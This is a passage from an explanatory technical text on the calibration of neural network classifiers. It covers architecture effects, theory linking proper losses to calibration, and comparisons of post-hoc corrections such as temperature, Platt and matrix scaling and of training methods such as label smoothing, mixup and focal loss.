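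Minderer and colleagues then asked why some families were better calibrated than others. Size didn't explain the difference, because at equal accuracy the Vision Transformers were better calibrated than the ResNets. Neither did the amount of pretraining, the general training a network gets before it trains on the task itself. They pretrained the same ResNet on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE, after correction with a fitted temperature, was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. That left architecture as the likely cause, but elimination can't confirm it, because the families also differed in how their developers had trained them. The pretraining result doesn't contradict the experiment with cars and trucks, because all these ResNets finished their training on the same ImageNet photographs.

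Calibration usually gets worse when test images differ from the training images. In the 2021 comparison, classification error and ECE both rose when photographs were blurred, pixelated or otherwise damaged, but they rose more slowly for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers. Larger models were also better calibrated than smaller ones on these damaged photographs, the reverse of the pattern on ordinary photographs.

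Some later classifiers are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. On a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs, ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older designs but fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer ones.

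That fall is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because unfamiliar images tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy. This moves an underconfident model closer to calibration and an overconfident one further from it. Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in one family of underconfident models. That family's advantage disappeared once they corrected its average confidence on ordinary images.

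Hekler and colleagues also retrained four of the designs on medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound and photographs of skin. On these images, the two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two based on transformers. An architecture that is well calibrated on ImageNet may therefore be less well calibrated on other images. The comparison included only one model of each design and did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and training method.

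### When minimising the loss gives calibration

A theory of miscalibration has to explain why the same loss gives calibrated networks in some cases and overconfident ones in others. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) found that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple remapping of its outputs would noticeably lower its expected loss. This condition is much weaker than knowing the true probabilities.

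A remapping is a relabelling of the forecasts, like the one that turned Cara's into Ben's. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, no remapping can improve them, because each already equals the frequency of its group. To get a version that also covers nearly calibrated models, Błasiok and colleagues allow only gradual remappings, from f to f + η(f), where η(f) changes by no more than f does. For yes/no outcomes y and squared loss, they define

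gap = average of (y − f)² − lowest possible average of (y − f − η(f))².

They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error,

smCE = highest possible average of (y − f) · η(f),

where η is again gradual and stays between −1 and 1. This is a different number from SmoothECE, but it too is zero only for perfect calibration and doesn't jump when forecasts change slightly. The theorem is

smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2 · smCE.

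The proof is short. Adding η(f) to the forecasts lowers the average squared loss by

2 · average of (y − f)η(f) − average of η(f)²,

which cannot exceed 2 · smCE. For the other inequality, write s for the smooth calibration error and take the η that attains it, but add only s · η(f) to the forecasts. The loss then falls by 2s² minus s² times the average of η(f)². Since η(f)² is never above 1, the fall is at least s².

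Cara's gap is 0.01, the miscalibration part of her Brier score. Her smooth calibration error is 0.05, and the gap lies between the square of that error (0.0025) and twice that error (0.10), as the theorem requires. A similar theorem holds for log loss, where the logits are remapped instead of the probabilities.

Using a proper loss is not enough to meet the condition. Błasiok and colleagues show this with a logistic regression that has a single input x. Half of the cases have the answer no, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have the answer yes, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, between −1 and 1, the true probability of yes is 0.5. But logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, and the one with the lowest log loss rises from about 0.19 to 0.81 across the overlap. The model could be perfectly calibrated by forecasting 0.5 for every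 case, but its loss would be higher. Remapping its outputs could flatten the middle of the curve and lower the loss further, but logistic regression can't produce a curve of that shape.

A deep network can express such remappings, since a few extra layers are enough to compute them. If one of them would clearly lower the training loss, training has probably found it already. But calibration depends on the loss on new data, and a remapping that lowers that loss can raise the training loss. For the overconfident classifier in the table above, reducing its confidence from 0.99 to 0.80 would lower its loss on new data from 0.929 to 0.500 but raise its training loss from 0.010 to 0.223, so training would not lead to this correction.

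When a large model trains on each example about once, its training loss is measured mostly on examples it hasn't seen before. That loss is therefore a fair estimate of loss on new data, and a remapping of the model's probabilities that improves one also improves the other. Błasiok and colleagues therefore expect such models to be calibrated even if their probabilities are far from the truth. This fits the experiment with fresh and repeated images. The same argument is the reason to expect base language models to be calibrated, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues later extended it to those models' free-text answers.

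Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth calibration error is at most √λ if training minimises squared loss plus λ times some measure of the model's complexity. They assume that the model family includes all the remapped versions, that remapping adds at most one unit of complexity, and that data is unlimited. Applying the theorem to real networks is partly guesswork, because it is unknown whether the usual training algorithm behaves like this. They call their conjecture that it picks up every easy improvement "informal and speculative".

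Two papers from 2025 replace that assumption with finite training sets, for yes/no problems. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove that the smooth calibration error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a term that grows with the flexibility of the model family and shrinks with more examples. The split is similar to the one Carrell and colleagues used, but comes with a guarantee. They apply it to several kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and two-layer networks. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, study training with a penalty of strength λ on the size of the fitted function, much like weight decay. They show that the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most the square root of λ plus whatever loss the training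 algorithm failed to remove.

This guarantee is loose, since even λ = 0.01 allows an error of 0.1. It also requires the model family to include remapped versions of its own models. Fujisawa and Futami prove that one common type of model meets this requirement with a single input but not with several, where they get only a weaker guarantee. Neither paper covers deep networks.

This account does not easily explain the underconfident image classifiers, because overfitting makes a network too confident. They may be underconfident because their training did not minimise plain log loss on ordinary photographs. Developers now often train on heavily altered copies of the images and add other measures against overfitting, which can reduce confidence. Hekler and colleagues list these techniques among the possible causes but did not test them separately. Whatever the cause, a simple remapping that raises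 the classifiers' confidence should lower their loss on ordinary photographs.

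## How can probabilities be corrected after training?

An overconfident network needs a remapping that training won't find, because the remapping would raise the training loss. Labelled examples from outside the training set can show what it should be. Post-hoc calibration uses such examples to fit a small function that adjusts the trained network's probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
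2. Run it on labelled examples that it did not train on, and record its logits or probabilities next to the right answers.
3. From a small family of maps, choose the one with the lowest log loss or squared error on these examples.
4. Test the map on further examples that played no part in training or fitting.

For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues trained networks on 45,000 images, fitted the correction maps on 5,000 and tested them on 10,000. Each map receives only the network's output, so two inputs with identical outputs get identical corrected probabilities.

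### Binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning turns a reliability diagram into a correction. It sorts the held-out predictions into bins and replaces every later prediction that falls in bin b with the frequency observed there,

q = (1 / n_b) · Σ y_i, summed over the n_b examples in bin b,

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. For the hundred predictions used earlier to illustrate ECE, it gives the corrected confidences of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The method assumes only that predictions in the same bin deserve the same probability. Its weakness is that each bin learns from its own examples alone. With 15 equally filled bins, 5,000 examples leave 333 per bin, and a frequency near 0.8 then has a standard error of about two percentage points.

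Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It assumes that the true probability never falls as the network's score rises, and it finds the map with this property that has the smallest squared error. The algorithm sorts the examples by score and starts with each outcome in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher average than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and averages all their outcomes. Suppose a spam filter gives eight emails increasing scores from 0.1 to 0.9, and the second, fifth, sixth and eighth are spam. The corrected probabilities are 0 for the first email, 1/3 for the next three, 2/3 for the three after that, and 1 for the last.

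| Step | Values, from lowest to highest score |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Merge the second and third | 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Add the fourth to them | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Merge the sixth and seventh | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| Add the fifth to them | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 |

No value is now higher than the next, so the algorithm stops. The end values, 0 and 1, each come from a single email. If a later email with the lowest score is spam, the log loss is infinite. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that isotonic regression did very badly on log loss for this reason, though its Brier scores were competitive with those of temperature scaling.

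Both methods correct one probability at a time. For K classes, the usual approach fits a separate map for each class against all the others, then divides the K results by their sum. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, point out that this division may undo the calibration. The most probable class can also change, and Guo and colleagues found that this tended to reduce accuracy.

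### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, uses a smooth S-shaped curve instead of steps. For a yes/no problem with logit z, the corrected probability of yes is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b))).

The number a stretches or compresses the logits, and b shifts them all up or down. Estimating these two numbers takes far fewer examples than estimating a set of bins. According to Kumar and colleagues, the number of examples required for a calibration error of ε grows as 1/ε² for maps with a few parameters, but as B/ε² for binning with B output values. The advantage depends on whether some choice of a and b gives roughly the right map.

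One case in which the shape is exactly right has bell-shaped logits. Suppose the logits of the yes cases follow a normal distribution with mean m₁, those of the no cases follow one with mean m₀, and both have variance s². By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds of yes, given z, is

z · (m₁ − m₀)/s² + a constant,

which is Platt scaling with a = (m₁ − m₀)/s². If the means are 3 and −3, the variance is 12 and the classes are equally common, then a is 0.5 and b is zero, so the correction halves every logit. If the two variances differ, a term in z² remains, which Platt scaling can't represent. Berta and colleagues therefore propose a quadratic version with three parameters, and it outperformed the simpler curves in their tests.

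### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, the positive temperature T:

q = softmax(z / T).

With logits of 4, 2 and 1, T = 1 gives the original probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, while T = 2 gives 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, and the softmax keeps that order too, so the network's answer and its accuracy stay the same. A user who has only the probabilities can make the same correction by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing the results by their sum.

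With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two predictions is more confident, even though it preserves the order of the classes within each one. For example, if one prediction has probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and another has 0.70, 0.30 and almost zero, their top probabilities at T = 2 become 0.55 and 0.60, so the second is now more confident. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC.

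Guo and colleagues choose T by minimising the log loss on the n held-out examples,

L(T) = −(1/n) · Σ log(probability of the right class at temperature T).

Temperature scaling can correct the yes/no classifier from the discussion of overfitting, which was right 80% of the time but always gave a confidence of 0.99. A confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a logit of 4.60 and 0.80 to a logit of 1.39, so the best temperature is 4.60/1.39, or about 3.3.

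Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss in this fit is a convex function of 1/T, so it has no false minima. If the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out data, exactly one temperature is best. At that temperature, the log loss on the held-out examples equals the average log loss expected if the corrected probabilities were true. If the network makes no mistakes on the held-out data, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence to 1. This can happen by luck when the held-out set is small, and the correction then makes overconfidence worse unless T is restricted to values of at least 1.

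Although the problem is easy, Berta and colleagues found that Guo and colleagues' published code did not always converge. On 1,365 combinations of a model and a tabular dataset, that code raised log loss by 0.028 on average, while a reliable implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. The code has since been fixed.

Instead of minimising log loss, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, choose T to match average confidence on the held-out data to accuracy. On eight image classifiers, the two rules gave similar temperatures, all between 1.07 and 2.28. The largest difference in ECE was half a percentage point, for a network whose ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with log loss and to 4.8% with the matching rule. The matching rule was clearly better in some artificial problems that Clarté and colleagues could solve exactly,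 so the choice may matter more on unusual data.

### What changing the temperature does

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to test whether a forecaster's probabilities varied too much or too little. They also establish three properties of the method that help explain its popularity.

A higher temperature always spreads a classifier's probabilities for a given input more evenly, as judged by entropy and most other reasonable measures of spread. This need not hold for a whole text from a language model, where the temperature acts on one token at a time. Temperature scaling also produces the distribution closest to the original among all those with the same entropy as its output. Closest here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions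 are. For example, a temperature of about 2.7 changes (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to (0.62, 0.26, 0.12), which raises the entropy from 0.36 to 0.90.

The third property concerns accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if a map multiplies the logits by a matrix, adds a constant to each, and never changes the top class for any logits, it must be equivalent to temperature scaling. Any more flexible map that never changes the top class has to be nonlinear.

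Changing T can make the overall share of each class wrong. Suppose a filter gives half of all emails a 0.999 probability of being spam and the other half 0.1, which implies that 55% are spam. At T = 2 the two probabilities become 0.97 and 0.25, and the implied share rises to 61%. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) proves that in a yes/no problem, changing T can also move the error rate implied by a model's probabilities to any value between 0 and 50%, while its actual errors stay exactly the same. A low implied error rate is therefore evidence that a task is easy only if someone has checked the calibration.

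### Separate corrections for each class

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and its own shift. Matrix scaling also lets the corrected logit of each class depend on the logits of all the others, so it can learn, for example, to lower "cat" when "dog" also scores highly. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, has the same form but starts from the logarithms of the probabilities, so it also works for classifiers that have no logits.

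| Method | Corrected probabilities | Parameters for K classes | For 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax(z / T) | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | softmax(v_k · z_k + b_k) | 2K | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | softmax(W z + b) | K(K + 1) | 10,100 |
| Dirichlet calibration | softmax(W log p + b) | K(K + 1) | 10,100 |

The derivation of Dirichlet calibration resembles that of Platt scaling. It assumes that, among the inputs of each true class, the network's lists of probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over such lists. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is a weighted sum of the log p values plus a constant, so Bayes' rule gives the formula in the table. Dirichlet calibration can still work well if the assumption is false, just as Platt scaling can when the logits are not bell-shaped.

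Separate corrections matter because a network can be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. Kull and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a wide ResNet trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. A statistical test at the 1% level then found no clear miscalibration in the top answers, but it found strong evidence of miscalibration for individual classes. The probabilities were systematically too high for one class and too low for another. Temperature scaling cut the class-wise error from 0.095 to 0.048, and using Dirichlet calibration instead cut it to 0.029.

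### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues tested these methods, apart from Dirichlet calibration, on 19 combinations of dataset and network. The table shows ECE in per cent for ten of them. Birds and Cars contain photographs of 200 bird species and 196 car models, SVHN contains images of house numbers, and 20 News and Reuters contain news articles. In the two SST tasks, the network classifies film reviews by sentiment.

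| Data and network | Before | Binning | Isotonic | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 1.74 | 4.29 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 |
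| SVHN, ResNet-152 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 20 News | 8.02 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |
| Reuters | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |
| SST, two classes | 6.63 | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| SST, five classes | 6.71 | 2.09 | 1.65 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 |

Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, removed more than nine tenths of the ResNet's measured miscalibration on CIFAR-100. It had the lowest ECE in ten of the fifteen image cases, which doesn't quite support Guo and colleagues' claim that it beat every other method on the image tasks. Other methods had lower ECE on Cars, on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 with the plain ResNet-110, and vector scaling was slightly better for two other CIFAR-100 networks. Temperature scaling was not the best method on any of the four text tasks, and on Reuters it slightly increased an already small ECE.

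Many of these differences are only a few tenths of a percentage point, too small to rank the methods on test sets of this size. The drop from 16.5% to 1.3% and the failure of matrix scaling on the datasets with a hundred or more classes are both much too large to be chance. The comparison supports temperature scaling as a good default for overconfident image classifiers, but it is weak evidence that one parameter is generally enough.

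### Why matrix scaling failed, and how penalties repair it

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling fits 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images, 50 per class. Most of the parameters describe how one class's logit should affect another class, and the held-out set contains few examples of any particular confusion. Matrix scaling can therefore fit chance patterns in those images, and it becomes overconfident just as the network did on its training data. On CIFAR-10, it fits only 110 parameters to the same number of images, and it did about as well as the other methods.

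Guo and colleagues concluded that a map with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small held-out set even with regularisation, which penalises large parameters. Kull and colleagues got better results by penalising only the squares of the matrix's off-diagonal entries and of the shifts. They left the diagonal free so that each class could have its own multiplier. Over 14 image networks, matrix scaling with this penalty had the best average rank on log loss. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, it lowered log loss from 1.694 to 1.074, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.092.

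Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts with temperature scaling and penalises every departure from it. The penalty grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of examples, so the map stays close to temperature scaling when data is scarce. On the same ResNet-110, matrix scaling without a penalty raised log loss by 35, while the structured version lowered it by 0.608. Temperature scaling alone lowered it by 0.602, so the thousands of extra parameters added almost nothing for that network. For the five-layer LeNet, the extra parameters doubled the improvement, from 0.134 to 0.273.

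### Larger comparisons

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, compares dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. It ranks methods by how much they lower the Brier score, which, unlike ECE, also penalises a map that damages discrimination. Binning methods did well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score, and smooth maps generally beat them.

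For yes/no problems, the best methods on average were the quadratic version of Platt scaling, ordinary Platt scaling on logits, and beta calibration, which is Dirichlet calibration for two classes. With more classes, structured matrix scaling did best on average, followed by its vector version and ordinary vector scaling. Matrix scaling without a penalty and Dirichlet calibration with a fixed penalty were hardly better than temperature scaling.

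How much a correction helped depended strongly on the model. *CalArena* reports each method's win rate, the share of rival methods it beats in an average experiment, and counts doing nothing as a method. On image problems with several classes, doing nothing had a win rate below 0.2, while structured matrix scaling reached nearly 0.95. On yes/no problems with older tabular models, doing nothing scored about 0.5 and the best method only about 0.6.

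*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) also found that correction can make predictions worse. It tested five methods on 21 kinds of classifier for yes/no problems with tabular data. Beta calibration lowered log loss in 67% of cases, but Platt scaling did so in only 50%, and the strongest models seldom gained from any correction. Part of the harm may come from training the corrected models on less data, since some examples had to be set aside. The poor result for Platt scaling may also depend on its input. In *CalArena*, Platt scaling did well on logits, but on older tabular models it made predictions worse when applied directly to probabilities.

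### Errors that one temperature cannot fix

Temperature scaling can only stretch or compress logits, so it can't undo a shift. Giving extra weight to one class during training tends to raise that class's probability everywhere, and correcting this calls for a shift, such as the b in Platt scaling. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which telephone customers will leave, tests combinations of decision trees trained with this kind of weighting. The weighting left their probabilities in two separate peaks, which temperature scaling failed to correct. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models.

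Probabilities are harder to correct when a network is equally confident about clear and ambiguous inputs. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies overlapping classes, where some inputs have a probability of 0.5 of belonging to each of two classes. A network that has fitted its training data closely may give 0.99 to one of the two and spread the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other classes. With 100 classes, a temperature that lowers the 0.99 to 0.50 leaves the other candidate with only 0.005, the same as each of the 98 impossible classes. That temperature also lowers the confidence on clear inputs with the same logits, although the network is always right about them.

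Chidambaram and Ge prove that this can't be avoided for networks that fit their training data perfectly and whose logits change little near the training examples. Even if one chooses T knowing the true probabilities, the remaining error grows with the overlap and with the logarithm of the number of classes. With many classes, the result is asymptotically no better than random guessing. The error here is the distance to the true probabilities for each input, a stricter standard than calibration and one that Ann's forecasts would also fail. The theorem shows that temperature scaling can't supply missing knowledge, but it doesn't rule out that the corrected confidences are calibrated.

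Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are less convincing than their proof. On two heavily overlapping clouds of points, they report a log loss of 4.30 after temperature scaling. A very high temperature would turn every prediction into 50/50 and give a log loss of 0.69, so a properly fitted temperature could not have done much worse than 0.69. They followed the implementation of Guo and colleagues, and the convergence fault in that implementation is a likely explanation for the high loss.

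Several groups have tried a more flexible approach, in which a small neural network chooses a different temperature for each input. This keeps the original answers and is nonlinear, as Mattei and Loureiro's theorem requires of anything beyond a single temperature. But it brings back many parameters, which increase the risk of overfitting.

### Checking the corrected probabilities

Fitting a correction takes less data than checking the result. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates that fitting a temperature in a yes/no problem takes about a twentieth of the data needed to measure calibration error without assumptions about its shape. After temperature or Platt scaling, nearly every input still has its own probability, so grouping predictions into bins gives only a lower limit on the error. A developer may therefore have improved a model's calibration without knowing how well calibrated it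 now is.

Kumar and colleagues address this with a method that combines scaling and binning. It divides the held-out data into three parts:

1. On the first part, fit a smooth map such as Platt scaling.
2. On the second, choose bins that each contain the same number of corrected probabilities.
3. On the third, find the average corrected probability in each bin, and output that average for every later prediction that falls there.

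The final model has only B possible outputs, so a tester can compare each one with an observed frequency. Ordinary binning also allows this, but it averages outcomes of 0 and 1, which vary widely. With fifty examples in a bin and a true frequency of 0.8, that average has a standard error of 0.057. The combined method averages the fitted probabilities instead. If these are spread evenly between 0.78 and 0.82, the standard error is below 0.002.

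Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the method needs B + 1/ε² examples to reach an error of ε with B output values, while histogram binning needs B/ε². For 100 output values and an error of 0.05, that is 500 examples instead of 40,000. In tests with 100 bins, its calibration error was 35% lower than that of histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and one-fifth as large on ImageNet. Kumar and colleagues guarantee that, apart from a small allowance for limited data, the squared calibration error is at most twice that of the best curve in the chosen family. If no curve in the family fits, the method may remain miscalibrated, but the tester can now measure by how much. Some detail is lost because all predictions in a bin get the same probability, though with many bins the increase in squared error is small.

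Every method here also assumes that later inputs resemble the held-out ones. The classifier with a temperature of 3.3 outputs 0.80 because it was right 80% of the time on the data used for fitting. If it is used at a hospital or with a camera where it is right only 60% of the time but its logits look the same, it will still output 0.80. The output doesn't reveal the change, so someone has to collect new labels and refit the map. A map with one or two parameters is practical here because a few hundred examples from the new setting may be enough to fit it.

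## Can a network be trained to give calibrated probabilities?

A correction fitted after training leaves the network unchanged. Researchers have also tried to prevent overconfidence during training by softening the labels, changing the loss, or training several networks and averaging their probabilities. Softer labels and changed losses mostly have the same effect as a fitted temperature. Averaging lowers confidence most on inputs unlike the training data, which a single temperature cannot do.

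### Softer labels

Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and log loss approaches its minimum only as the logits grow without limit. Label smoothing spreads a small share α of the target evenly over all K classes:

target = 1 − α + α/K for the right class, and α/K for every other class.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and a larger gap increases the loss.

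But the smoothed loss is no longer lowest at the true probability. For a class with true probability q, it is lowest at (1 − α)q + α/K, so even with unlimited data the network would give only 0.91 to the correct class of an image that leaves no doubt. Label smoothing therefore offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting with underconfidence of its own, and the best α depends on how much the network overfits. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the best α kept falling as they trained a network on more CIFAR-10 images.

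Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared label smoothing with a fitted temperature. For a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, smoothing cut ECE from 15.0% to 2.4%, and the temperature cut it to 2.1%. On ImageNet, ECE fell from 7.1% to 3.5% with smoothing and to 2.2% with a temperature. For next-word predictions in English–German translation, ECE was 1.9% with smoothing and 1.8% with a temperature. Smoothing improved the translations but gave a worse log loss than ordinary training at every temperature tried.

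The same experiments showed that label smoothing has the side effect of pulling the network's internal representations of each class into a tight cluster, which erases information about which other classes an image resembles. Müller and colleagues showed this loss by training small student networks to imitate the outputs of larger teacher networks on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more errors than the other teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%).

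Mixup softens labels by blending training examples. It draws two examples and a random weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains on

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with target y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. A setting, also called α, controls the blending: small values keep λ near 0 or 1, and α = 1 makes all values equally likely. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, report these results for an 18-layer ResNet, in per cent:

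| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 2.3 | 78.3 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2 | 1.9 | 79.6 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0 | 10.0 | 79.5 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 95.5 | 8.9 | 79.1 | 6.6 |

Mild mixup improved calibration slightly, but strong mixup made the network underconfident. Label smoothing had helped greatly in the 2019 comparison with temperature scaling, but it made calibration worse here, probably because this ResNet had much less overconfidence to offset.

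Mixup also gives the network a practically endless supply of new images, which could by itself reduce overfitting. To test this, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended the images but gave each blend the full label of whichever image had the larger share. The calibration benefit disappeared, so the soft labels matter.

### Losses that push less hard towards certainty

Focal loss leaves the labels alone and reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently. If p is the probability of the right class,

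focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p,

where γ = 0 gives ordinary log loss. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, show that this multiplies the gradient, the signal that changes the last layer's weights, by

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) · log p.

With γ = 3, the factor is 1.1 at p = 0.2, 0.39 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. The network still learns from examples it gets wrong, but training does little to raise a probability from 0.9 to 0.99.

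Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If an event has a true probability of 0.9, the expected focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at a forecast of about 0.65. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that each training example has a single label, for which the loss is still lowest at p = 1. A network that can fit every label separately therefore moves towards certainty, but more slowly. If a network can't fit every label separately, it may end up underconfident.

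Another approach adds a penalty for miscalibration to the usual loss. Ordinary ECE jumps at bin boundaries, while training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Soft-binned ECE solves this by giving each prediction a partial share in several bins. Maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) does without bins and compares pairs of predictions:

MMCE² = average over all pairs i, j of (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) · k(r_i, r_j).

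Here r is the confidence, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and k is largest when the two confidences are close. If predictions with similar confidence tend to miss in the same direction, the products are positive and the penalty grows.

Computing these penalties on the training data can make them ineffective. A network that classifies nearly all its training examples correctly with confidence near 1 is calibrated on those examples, so the penalty almost vanishes just as overconfidence on new data grows. This may explain why MMCE did poorly when Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on eleven combinations of dataset and network. The table shows ECE in per cent for six of these combinations, before and after fitting a temperature. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

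| Data and network | Log loss | Brier score | Log loss + MMCE | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 → 3.42 | 6.52 → 3.64 | 15.32 → 2.38 | 7.81 → 4.01 | 4.50 → 2.00 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 20.98 → 4.27 | 5.17 → 2.29 | 19.13 → 3.06 | 12.89 → 7.52 | 3.73 → 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 → 1.35 | 1.82 → 1.08 | 4.56 → 1.19 | 2.96 → 1.67 | 1.55 → 0.95 |
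| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 → 5.48 | 4.44 → 4.13 | 13.01 → 5.55 | 15.23 → 6.51 | 1.76 → 1.76 |
| 20 News | 17.92 → 2.39 | 13.58 → 3.22 | 15.48 → 6.78 | 4.79 → 2.54 | 6.92 → 2.19 |
| SST, two classes | 7.37 → 2.62 | 9.01 → 2.79 | 5.03 → 4.02 | 4.84 → 4.11 | 9.19 → 1.83 |

The focal loss column uses γ = 5 for examples whose correct class has a probability below 0.2, and γ = 3 for the rest. After temperature scaling, this version had a lower ECE than ordinary training in all eleven cases, though the difference on CIFAR-10 was at most 0.4 points. On the SST film reviews, its ECE was higher than ordinary training's before scaling. A temperature of 0.7 fixed this by sharpening its probabilities, which suggests that it had been underconfident. Training on the Brier score, which is proper, gave much of the same benefit on images, because its push towards certainty also fades near p = 1. But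 it raised the error rate on Tiny-ImageNet from 49.8% to 53.2%.

### Does this training leave less to correct?

After temperature scaling, label smoothing had a higher ECE than ordinary training in all eleven cases, although its ECE had usually been lower before. Wang and colleagues based an objection to the whole approach mainly on this reversal. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a smaller network on news articles, five times each. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an ECE of 6.4%, compared with 2.7% for label smoothing and 3.0% for focal loss. Temperature scaling reversed the order, giving 0.95% for ordinary training, 2.5% for label smoothing and 1.4% for focal loss.

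Their explanation is that a penalty on confidence compresses the logits and erases differences between easy and hard examples. They recorded when the network learned each training image for good. After ordinary training, the images that took longer to learn still had visibly lower logits. With label smoothing, the logits of early and late images overlapped in a narrow range, and no function of the outputs can restore the lost difference. Wang and colleagues also tried an inverted focal loss, which gives more weight to confident examples. It made overconfidence worse, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than ordinary training on both CIFAR datasets.

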